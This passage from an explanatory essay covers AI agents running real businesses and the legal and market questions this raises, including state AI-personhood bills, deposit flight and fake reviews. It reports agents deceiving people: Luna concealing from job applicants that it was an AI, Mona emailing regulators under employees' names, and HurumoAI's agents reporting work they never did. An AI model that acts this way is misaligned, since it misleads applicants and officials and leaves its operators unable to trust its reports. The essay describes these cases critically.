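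When LoPucki wrote in 2018, most US states would register a company without asking who controlled it. A bill to require disclosure had been before Congress for nine years, and LoPucki thought it was unlikely to pass. Congress passed a version of the bill, the Corporate Transparency Act, at the start of 2021. From January 2024, most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. They had to name everyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it, and send an image of each person's passport or similar document. FinCEN expected every company to have at least one such person, so a company with no members and only software in control would have had difficulty completing the form truthfully.

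That obligation ended for American companies in March 2025, when FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. A company formed abroad still has to report if it registers to do business in a US state, but it does not have to name beneficial owners who are US persons. Under this rule, Sam could form his LLC in Virginia and withdraw from it without telling FinCEN. The rule leaves much of the checking of company owners to banks. LoPucki wrongly predicted that Congress would not act, but for American companies the outcome is now close to what he feared.

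The European Union still requires companies to report their beneficial owners, and every member state keeps a register of them. If a company can't identify an owner, it must name its senior managers, so the register should contain a human name either way. The EU's Court of Justice ended general public access in November 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy, but authorities kept their access. Later legislation lets journalists and others with a legitimate interest get access, and a regulation with common rules for the whole EU applies from July 2027. A register can show that a company has a named manager, but it is much less likely to show that the manager approves whatever a program suggests.

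### State laws against AI personhood

At least nine US state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that supporters of these laws worry companies could use AI personhood to escape responsibility for what their software does.

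Tennessee has probably joined them. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that its bill passed the Senate 26–6 and the House 93–2, and *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026), also from AI Law Wiki, reports that the governor signed it. The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June, but that list was probably out of date, because unless the governor vetoed the bill, it would have become law by about 8 May even without a signature.

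A simple ban on AI personhood does not cover Bayern's company. Idaho's law, which AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes as the first of its kind, denies legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. But the LLC is already a legal person, and it would own the property and sign the contracts, so Sam's program would not be claiming personhood. Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person", none of which describes an LLC either.

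Bills in Missouri and Ohio would go further. Missouri's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would not allow an AI system to be recognised as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in a similar role. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from legal personhood. BeInCrypto reports that the Ohio bill would also bar AI from management posts and from independently holding or controlling property.

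Either bill would cover an LLC that openly appointed a program as its manager. Bayern's operating agreement makes the program's output binding on the company without appointing the program to any position. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to a "similar role" under Missouri's bill or control of property under Ohio's. The bills would be even harder to apply to a human manager who always follows the software's advice, since the human holds the post and can in principle refuse. The internal affairs doctrine also limits what one state can do, because an LLC formed in Virginia would normally remain under Virginia's management rules while doing business in Missouri. If Missouri tried to keep out companies run by software, its officials would first have to discover which companies those were.

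## Businesses run by software

Several real businesses have already had an AI agent as their manager. Such an agent has to hire people, spend money, make contracts and sell things for more than they cost. The best-documented trials come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real settings. Both have published many of their agents' mistakes, which makes their accounts more believable, though both also benefit from the publicity.

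### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. An agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, over the workplace chat program Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. The trial therefore tested whether Claudius could run a shop, but not whether an outside supplier would accept it as a customer.

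The shop lost money, for many reasons according to Anthropic. Claudius priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were almost all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

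Claudius also wrote as if it were a human. On 31 March it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons. The next morning it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase, with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and better tools. The agent, Claudius, could now always see what it had paid for an item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A second agent designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss.

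It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the models, because much else changed at the same time. Anthropic found that making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most useful changes. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts. An agent called Seymour Cash, which Anthropic installed as chief executive to impose discipline, probably helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message it set a quarterly sales target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining amount by $63.55.

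People still did much of the work, including delivering the goods, stacking the shelves and getting the agents out of bad deals. Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so it had to go through a human for every purchase. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures include staff time, rent or the cost of running the models.

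A version of the agent did worse with less friendly customers. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked it into giving its stock away, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was far more positive by June 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as doubting that humans could run the vending business much better. But when about 25 Fortune journalists tried another of the company's agents, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the goods were due, and they arrived just in time. Petersson said that such agents do well with one task but struggle with a hundred at once.

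### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, on 10 April 2026. Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent called Luna. Luna's mission was to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and uses a faster Google model for speech.

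Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and designed the logo. The trade site blooloop reports that Luna also found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them afterwards. Like workers on RentAHuman, these contractors worked for an AI agent, but Luna found them through ordinary channels.

Luna hired the shop's staff in the same way, posting the job advertisements and holding about 20 video interviews with its camera off. It hired two people after calls of 5 to 15 minutes and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. These details come from Blockchain News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store*, which took them from a newsletter, so they are less certain than the rest.

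Luna sometimes didn't tell applicants that it was an AI because it judged that doing so would make hiring harder, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. When one applicant remarked that he couldn't see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. He may well not have known until then that he was talking to an AI. He could still have found out that Andon Labs would be his employer, but he might also have wanted to know that his manager would be software.

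The shop began badly. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale. Its mistakes in the work schedule closed the shop for three days, and it kept ordering candles. By late April the shop had lost $13,000. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

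The founders caused some of the poor sales by leaving out price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wanted an Olipop, a brand of soda, but had to order it by phone instead of buying it from the clerk. Luna told him that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) quotes Felix Johnson, who leads the shop's staff, as saying, "We're not pushing sales." On the other hand, the New York Times wrote about the shop in its second week, publicity that an ordinary gift shop would not have had. Andon Market's sales are therefore only a rough guide to how well an agent could run a normal shop.

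### The dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) shows a good deal of human involvement.

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy when the shop opened and later lost track of it.
2. The employee kept arriving late, and Luna took no action over the contract for months.
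3. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
4. Luna recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

By the company's account, Luna had help raising the matter and did not have the final say. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, gives Luna a larger role, writing that it went through the termination process and informed the employee and the other staff. Both accounts could be right if Luna wrote the messages and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, ended the contract.

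The reports also differ on what happened before the dismissal. Stan writes that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* counts 27 late arrivals among the staff and says Luna answered each with some version of "no worries". After the slow dismissal, Luna hastily recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

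Luna seems to have been pleasant to work for but to have left much of the managing to others. One clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and another, quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. When one employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account.

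### Luna's sponsors

The shop's website calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and names Luna as the owner, but software can't legally own a shop. Luna also told a reporter that it had signed the lease, but the founders had signed it. Petersson has been more careful. He told USA Today, according to the personal finance site Moneywise, that the founders had to sign the lease but that Luna otherwise had full autonomy.

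Even this leaves out most of what people did for the shop. Andon Labs obtained the permits, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

| What the shop needed | Who provided it | Could a better model do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant | The founders signed the lease | No, because a landlord needs a tenant who can be sued |
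| Starting money | The founders put $100,000 in a bank account | Only if an earlier business had earned the money |
| Permits | Andon Labs obtained them | No, if the permit needs a legally responsible holder |
| An employer | Andon Labs employs all the staff | No, because software can't be a party to an employment contract |
| Approval of large purchases | Andon Labs' operations team | Yes, if the company trusted its decisions |
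| Access to an AI model | Andon Labs pays Anthropic | No, though the shop's profits could cover the bill |

Andon Labs chose to provide some of this help. It says it employs the staff itself, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. According to the German retail news site etailment, they also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Andon Labs could let Luna make large purchases without approval, but if it stopped being the employer, another person or company would have to take its place.

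### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs put another agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm, which also needed food registration and fresh ingredients. The company signed the lease and sent it to Mona, which drew up a list of tasks that included the landlord's approvals and a $13,000 deposit. Within days Mona advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, and it later hired two.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the café took 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks. That is revenue before costs, and the deposit alone was nearly three times as large. The total may include two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 free coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If it includes both, they made up more than a quarter of the revenue, and a café can't count on such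 deals every two weeks.

Mona's mistakes resembled Luna's. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m. and brought in a barista on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery, and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona then suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The same account describes Mona ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were spoiling.

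After two weeks, Mona had also emailed the city's regulators in the names of two employees. This matters more to the strong claim than the eggs do, because an official with questions about such an email would have gone to an employee who hadn't written it. The agent used these false identities even though Andon Labs backed it the whole time.

Petersson says the café later passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. That would show that the inspectors were satisfied with the working conditions, but not that they would accept software as an employer.

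### What it would take to pay its own way

An agent that runs a business could do without its sponsors' money, though not their names, if the business met this condition:

revenue > goods + wages + rent + model costs

Model costs are the fees for running the AI, which rise with the amount of text it reads and writes. Etailment reports that Andon Market took in about $20,000 in roughly its first five months and ran up about the same amount in model costs. The SFGate reporter, however, thought revenue was far below model costs. Andon Market's other costs have to be estimated.

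| Item | Five months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 | Reported |
| Model fees | $20,000 | Reported |
| Rent | $37,500 | Five months at $7,500 |
| Wages | $26,400 | One clerk at $22 an hour, eight hours a day for 150 days |
| Goods | $10,000 | Assumes that goods cost half their selling price |

On these figures, the shop cost $93,900 to run and lost $73,900. The wage estimate is probably low, since reports mention two or three employees and hourly pay of $22 to $24. The table also leaves out the painters, the furniture, the unsold candles and the time Andon Labs' own staff spent on the shop.

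With the same costs and margins, the shop would need to sell about $1,120 of goods a day to break even. It has been selling about $130. Luna estimated the break-even point at about $500 a day, but if half of that pays for stock, the rest covers only the rent. Even if the AI were free, the shop would have to sell about $850 a day to break even.

Luna's model fees currently come to about $4,000 a month, which would pay for roughly 180 hours of a clerk's time, slightly more than a full-time job. Model prices could fall, and a manager that works around the clock may be worth more than one clerk.

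Reports on the shop's $100,000 budget seem to contradict each other. Entrepreneur, relaying a New York Times article from August, says that Luna was "down $62,000", which would leave $38,000. In September, etailment reported that just over $60,000 was left, and the SFGate reporter also gave a figure of $60,000. The shop had taken in only about $20,000 since April, so the balance can't have risen by $22,000 in a few weeks unless somebody added money.

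The simplest explanation is that the word "to" was left out and the budget was down to $62,000 in August, in which case it fell by only about $2,000 more by September. The $62,000 could also be the total loss including model fees. The budget had shrunk by about $40,000, and adding $20,000 in fees gives almost the same figure. Either way, the September balance is the safer number because two reports give the same figure for it.

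None of these reports specifies which costs the $100,000 budget covers, but judging by that balance, it has almost certainly not covered both rent and wages in full. If the shop's revenue went into the same account, Luna had $120,000 available and spent about $60,000. Rent and a single clerk would have cost about $63,900, even before stock and painters. If the revenue went elsewhere, the account paid out only about $40,000, and rent alone would have used up nearly all of it. The model fees are probably separate too, since etailment describes them as a bill that Andon Labs has to pay.

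Luna's remaining $60,000 therefore makes the shop look healthier than it is. An agent without a sponsor would have had to pay every bill from the same account. On the estimates above, it would now have about $26,000 of the original $100,000 left, and at that rate it would run out in less than two months. The September figures seem to be the latest published, so it is unclear whether sales have since improved.

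### Businesses with no premises

An online business has no rent to pay and may need no staff, which could make it easier for an agent to support itself. Those savings alone would not have made Andon Market profitable, because it would still have spent about $30,000 on goods and model fees to earn $20,000. An online shop also has no passers-by, so it has to attract every customer through advertising, search results or word of mouth.

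Businesses run by AI agents have done poorly in the documented cases. The online shops in Andon Labs' contest sold very little and lost money, and Bottleneck Labs' agent did no better with its phone app.

The longest of these trials is HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded in June 2025 with two AI agents as co-founders and three more as employees. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he says the agents built and named Sloth Surf, an app for people tempted to waste time online. A user about to watch videos can send an agent to watch them instead and email a summary. After nearly a year, the app had what Ratliff called a decent number of users, but the company had earned nothing. Its AI chief executive, Kyle, had pitched to investors without success.

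Ratliff complained mainly that the agents made things up. They would phone him to report work they had never done, and he came to assume that about 10% of what they told him was false. They also had trouble supervising a human intern, because they forgot what they had asked her to do. Invented reports may be harder to catch in an online business than in a shop, where a clerk can see that the shelves are empty.

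HurumoAI also shows that an agent may be good enough for a platform that prohibits it. Each agent set up its own profile on LinkedIn, whose terms don't allow bots, and LinkedIn quickly removed every profile except Kyle's. Kyle posted business advice and gathered more than 300 connections. Ratliff thinks most of them knew it was an AI. LinkedIn's marketing department then invited Kyle to give a video talk to more than 500 employees. The company banned it the next day. A business that finds its customers through such a platform could lose them just as suddenly.

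Like the agent at Bottleneck Labs, HurumoAI had a sponsor, Ratliff, who created both the company and its agents. A handful of trials can't rule out that an agent somewhere runs a profitable online business, and its owner might keep quiet to avoid competitors or a ban. But people who sell AI tools have a strong reason to publicise a success, and claims of easy profits need at least a set of accounts that includes the model fees and the owner's time.

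In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent that it says can run any company "fully autonomously", with access to email, phone and banking. People can join a waiting list to hand a business over to it. Anyone who hands one over will be a sponsor too, since the business already has an owner and a bank account.

### What a better model would change

Most mistakes in these trials were failures of ability. Luna forgot its own handbook, Claudius sold cubes at a loss, and Mona didn't realise that eggs need a stove. Newer models may well avoid such mistakes, and the second phase of Project Vend suggests that better tools can prevent some of them without a new model. Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, after Anthropic had released more capable models, so the shop's results probably understate what an agent could do now. Petersson has said that Andon Labs will switch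 to better models during the lease and that a profit is feasible.

An AI manager that is better at business may not be better for its staff. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad deals came from its training to be helpful, which made it behave more like a friend than a trader. Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. An AI manager that never gives away stock might also be less forgiving about 27 late arrivals, which would make the human review before a dismissal more important than it was in August.

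An AI agent that ran a shop perfectly would still need somebody to sign the lease and employ the staff. A company without members, if the courts allowed one, could do both in its own name, but it would still need people for its bank account and taxpayer number. A profitable business could pay people to sponsor it, as North Korea's remote workers paid their helpers. Andon Market makes no profit, so it depends on a sponsor that is willing to lose money on an experiment.

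## What would change in markets if software acted without a visible human

One shop overstocked with candles has little effect on anyone outside Andon Labs, but markets could change a good deal if millions of people used agents. The effects would depend on who, if anyone, the agents act for. A delegated agent mainly saves its principal time. A concealed agent can mislead people who rely on reviews, job applications and past records. An ownerless agent would earn money that nobody has a clear right to spend. Warnings about AI in the economy often fail to distinguish these three cases.

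People have observed some of these effects in real markets. Economists and consultants have modelled others based on assumptions, and the rest is conjecture.

### Cheaper deals with delegated agents

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist partly because using a market is expensive. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. If they are high enough, a company does better to employ somebody than to buy the work outside. They also prevent many small deals, because a deal is worth making only if:

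value to the buyer − cost to the seller > transaction costs

Suppose Sam would pay up to $30 to have his logo adjusted, and a designer would do it for $20. The deal would create $10 for them to share. But if Sam needs half an hour to find and brief the designer, and values that time at $25, he keeps the old logo. If an agent could find and brief the designer for $1, the deal would be worthwhile, with $9 left to share.

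Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to AI agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay human intermediaries, such as in property and job search. These markets involve large sums, many possible partners and one side that knows much more than the other. People would first give agents single tasks within their existing processes, then leave most routine steps to them, and eventually redesign the whole process around agents that deal with other agents. These predictions are conjecture, though they follow from a well-established theory.

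Agents could also start bargaining earlier than people do and hold out longer. A person wants to finish negotiating because they have other uses for their time, while negotiating takes an agent only computing power. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

Easier search doesn't necessarily lower prices. Large price differences between similar goods remained after the internet let buyers compare them in seconds, though many economists had expected those prices to come together. Some sellers made their offers harder to compare. Where products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because a buyer who finds exactly the right thing will pay more for it. Shahidi and colleagues think agents would help buyers most in markets where companies profit from customers' mistakes. Many people choose a phone contract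 that doesn't suit how they use their phone, and an agent could work out a better one from their past bills.

South Korea already has some real-world evidence of such savings. Under a scheme that began in February 2026, approved companies check consenting customers' incomes and credit scores and automatically ask banks to lower the interest on their existing loans. By the end of July, about 162,000 people had saved a combined 100.3 billion won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could soon get you more interest on your money*. That is about 610,000 won each, or roughly $460. The requests may not need an AI agent, but they suggest that many borrowers could have had a lower rate and had never asked for one.

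How much a shopper saves also depends on who built the agent. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent supplied by a platform a "bowling-shoe agent", after the shoes rented at bowling alleys. It is convenient and works well on that platform, but it may steer the customer towards whatever earns the platform most. A customer's own agent can compare several platforms if those platforms allow it access. Amazon has blocked Meta's assistant Muse, and Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents, according to Hunton. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that in March a federal judge in California temporarily stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping tool on Amazon. Shahidi told LaMontagne that customers could end up with either kind of agent, depending on what companies build and what regulators protect.

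### Too many applications

Even an honest agent with a known principal can make a market worse for other people. Suppose 1,000 people want 100 similar jobs. If each person applies for 10, every employer receives 100 applications. If agents make applying effortless and everyone applies for all 100, every employer receives 1,000. At five minutes each, an employer needs about 83 hours to read them instead of eight, and still only 100 people get hired. An applicant gains nothing by holding back, because someone who sends 10 applications is competing with people who send 100.

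Economists call this congestion, and employers have already seen some of it. Shahidi and colleagues cite a New York Times article from June 2025 in which many firms reported several times as many applications as in previous years. Most of that increase probably came from people using chatbots to write letters, since few had agents that could apply for them. Employers can use software to read the applications, but then both sides pay for computing and end up with the same 100 hires.

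Agents could also burden websites with extra visits. A person might look at five shops before buying a kettle, while an agent could look at 500, and each shop pays for the servers that respond. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a way for sites to charge programs for each page they request. A small fee for each job application would work the same way, but it would also deter applicants who are short of money.

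### Bank deposits and the $47 billion estimate

Banks profit from a transaction cost, the trouble of comparing accounts and moving money. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote on 27 September 2026 that US checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. At those rates, $10,000 earns $10 a year in the average checking account and $330 to $500 in the alternatives. An agent could move Sam's spare cash to a better account and bring it back before his bills were due. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* describes a San Francisco start-up, Rivo, that already does this with short-term government debt. Slok warned that if every household used such agents, banks could lose much of the cheap money they lend out.

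Press reports often add that this would cost banks $47 billion a year, but they disagree about the number's source. Hunton calls it "one estimate" without saying whose. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) puts it directly after Slok's interest rates, so a reader would probably assume it is his. The Swedish site Dagens PS attributes it to the Financial Times in *Storbankernas rädsla*. The calculation appears in iProfesional's *Agentes de IA que asisten a ahorristas podrían costarle a los bancos*, which seems to be a Spanish translation of the Financial Times column.

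JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Money-market funds, which invest in safe short-term debt, pay close to 3%. At that rate, the deposits would earn roughly $48 billion a year.

$1.6 trillion × 3% = $48 billion

The published $47 billion figure presumably comes from a deposit total slightly below $1.6 trillion. The figure covers three banks and doesn't use Slok's rates. It also assumes that the banks pay 3% on every dollar, including the money customers keep for next week's rent. The banks would lose nearly half of their combined annual profit, but according to the column, this probably won't happen. Many people won't hand their finances to a technology company, and some keep a large balance for convenience.

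The $47 billion figure has also changed meaning as other sites repeated it. iProUP's *Agentes de IA amenazan depósitos bancarios y ponen en riesgo u$s500.000 millones* presents it as the cost of paying 3% on the core deposits of the whole US banking system. By the site's own figures, those deposits are about $16 trillion (80% of $20 trillion), and 3% of that would be $480 billion, roughly ten times as much.

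Reuters made a separate calculation for more than 500 US banks. Computer Weekly's *Banks’ AI cost-cutting benefits won’t last, will ‘erode’ profits* reports one by the consultancy McKinsey for the whole world. All the results below are modelled, and they can't be added together because they cover different or overlapping deposits.

| Reported by | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| iProfesional | Three large banks pay 3% on deposits that now earn nothing | $47 billion a year in extra interest |
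| Korea JoongAng Daily, from Reuters | US savings deposits of $3.8 trillion earn 4% | $79 billion a year in extra interest, enough to wipe out the net income of 32 banks |
| iProfesional | All US deposits earn something close to market rates | About $500 billion off the value of US banks, once |
| Computer Weekly, from McKinsey | 5% to 10% of current-account balances move to the best rates | Banks' profits from deposits fall by 20% or more |

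The $500 billion figure is based on how banks value cheap deposits when they buy other banks, usually at 2% to 3% of the balances. The midpoint of that range, applied to $20 trillion in deposits, gives $500 billion. Counting only core deposits gives $400 billion.

Savers have already moved large sums without AI agents. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* reports that Chinese users had put $268 billion of idle cash into one money-market fund, Yu'e Bao, by 2017. Raisin, a marketplace that places savings with banks offering better rates, has attracted more than $80 billion. These observed movements suggest that convenience matters at least as much as intelligence.

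Nobody has yet reported a large movement of deposits caused by AI agents, but bank shares have fallen. Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty* reports that an index of 24 US banks dropped by 10.2% from its peak on 17 August, and that an Axios journalist linked part of the fall to Muse. But Meta launched Muse on 8 September, three weeks after the peak. In a late-September survey, more than half of institutional investors named rising interest rates as the biggest risk to bank shares, and very few named AI agents. At JPMorgan Chase and Citi, Muse also can't do most of what Slok described, because those banks don't let outside agents move money. Wells Fargo lets customers use such agents at their own risk. Plaid connects Muse to bank accounts, but its announcement mentions only sharing balances and other data, not transfers.

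If deposits started earning 3%, the banks' $47 billion would go to their customers. Gulf News' *Could AI help customers earn more from their bank cash?* (2026) points out that money moved from one bank to another stays in the banking system. The writer, a banker with 40 years' experience, thinks banks are more likely to keep the deposits and pay more for them. Borrowers might then bear some of that cost through higher loan rates, which is closer to Slok's worry.

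A sudden movement would be more dangerous than a gradual one. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated bank with fifteen depositors, who decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays from its cash first and then sells assets at a discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a bank owes its depositors $100 in equal shares and has $20 in cash and $90 in loans. It is solvent by $10, but it can sell the loans quickly only for 80 cents on the dollar. If nine depositors withdraw $60, the bank uses its cash and sells $50 of loans to raise the other $40. It now has $40 in loans and owes $40. The tenth withdrawal makes it insolvent, so every remaining depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others.

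Agents built on the same model and reading the same news might all decide to withdraw deposits within minutes. Korinek (2025), in slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, says the next crash may come from AI agents because they are faster and harder to understand than earlier software. He compares them with the automated selling of 1987, when share prices collapsed. This is conjecture. Deposit insurance would also give most households' agents little reason to join a bank run.

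### One operator who looks like many people

Someone dealing with concealed agents may not know how many people are behind them. Suppose a shop has 40 honest reviews with an average of 3.5 stars. If its owner has agents add 60 five-star reviews under different names, the average rises to 4.4. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to gain undue influence. Shahidi and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to detect when agents do most of the writing.

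Before AI agents, someone had to write each fake review, and hurried writers repeated phrases that gave the fraud away. An agent can write 60 reviews in different styles for almost nothing, so the main remaining cost is the accounts that post them. If an account costs $2 to open, 60 reviews cost a shop $120. If checks on new users raise the price of an account to $20, the reviews cost $1,200 and may no longer be worth it.

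A reputation also keeps sellers honest because they can lose it. A freelancer with 200 good ratings on one account has a strong reason to finish a dull job properly. An operator with 20 accounts can let one collect complaints and carry on with the others. Clients who know this will probably trust new accounts less, which would make it harder for honest newcomers to get started.

Competition can disappear in the same way. Sam might ask three freelancers for quotes on a website and take the cheapest. If one operator sent all three, Sam has learned nothing about the going rate. A company that pays three outside reviewers to check a design has a similar problem if all three use the same AI model, since they may well miss the same mistake.

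North Korea's IT workers, who applied for jobs under many invented names, are the best observed example of such deception, although they were human. AI agents would make it cheaper to write the applications and do the work, but each identity would still need documents and perhaps a face.

The signals people use to judge each other can become less reliable even when nobody uses a false identity. An application letter written for a particular job used to show that the applicant cared enough to spend an hour on it. Employers can no longer assume that, because a chatbot can write such a letter in ten seconds. The change observed on Upwork after ChatGPT appeared was modest, since a freelancer's record kept most of its value for predicting who got hired.

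Two field experiments on hiring found benefits from AI, but real people were applying in both, so neither tested a concealed applicant. In one, by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), cited by Shahidi and colleagues, software that helped people with their written applications significantly increased hiring. In the other, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found that job seekers could do better when an AI interviewed them than when a person did. Giving writing help to only some applicants also measures their advantage over the others. If everyone had the same help, much of that advantage might disappear, and employers would receive equally polished letters.

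Good field data on concealed agents will be hard to collect, because an agent that conceals itself successfully looks like a person in the records. The count of agents on RentAHuman, for example, depends on labels that nobody can check. Researchers could run their own agents in a real market and compare them with people, but this would deceive the other users.

### Buyers who don't care

Some buyers may not mind that an agent did the work, as long as the work is good. The Remote Labor Index applies roughly this standard, since its evaluators judge only the finished files. If Sam orders a logo, likes it and pays $50, he has what he wanted, and the logo is still the same if he learns that software drew it.

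This reply is convincing when the buyer can inspect the result and needs nothing else from the seller, but weaker when defects show up later. The client for GPT-5.5's bathroom project would have been satisfied with the attractive picture until a builder opened the misshapen 3D model. Buyers may also care who sees their confidential files, or who will fix a program when it breaks in six months. For some products, people pay partly because a human made them. Shahidi and colleagues cite 2022 research by Longoni and others, which found that people believe news less when it comes from generative AI.

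Other people can also be harmed even when the buyer is satisfied. A shop with 60 false reviews may sell decent shoes to a customer who never regrets buying them, while a better shop loses the sale. The case for letting concealed agents work is therefore much stronger for designing a logo than for writing a review, giving a reference or casting a vote, because each of those is supposed to come from a separate person.

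Hiding who is behind a deal can also be fair. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, because sellers would have raised their prices if they had known the buyer. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could give ordinary people similar protection. For example, a job applicant's agent could ask about maternity leave without the employer learning which applicant was interested. The agent wouldn't have to pose as a human, because the employer could know it was talking to software and still not know what the applicant was planning.

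### What an ownerless agent would need to survive

An ownerless agent would have to earn more than it costs to run, and someone would have to keep supplying it with computing power. If it sold digital work, it could avoid the rent and wages that were too much for Andon Market's budget. Its largest expense would probably be computing, including computing used for failed work.

Failures become expensive on long jobs. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. The length of task at which it succeeds half the time is then a kind of half-life:

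average number of attempts = 2^(length of task ÷ half-life)

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours needs two attempts on average to finish a 16-hour job and 32 to finish an 80-hour job. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of the same data suggests that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. If the decline is moderate, the 80-hour job would take between eight and nine attempts, and the agent would still pay for a lot of wasted work.

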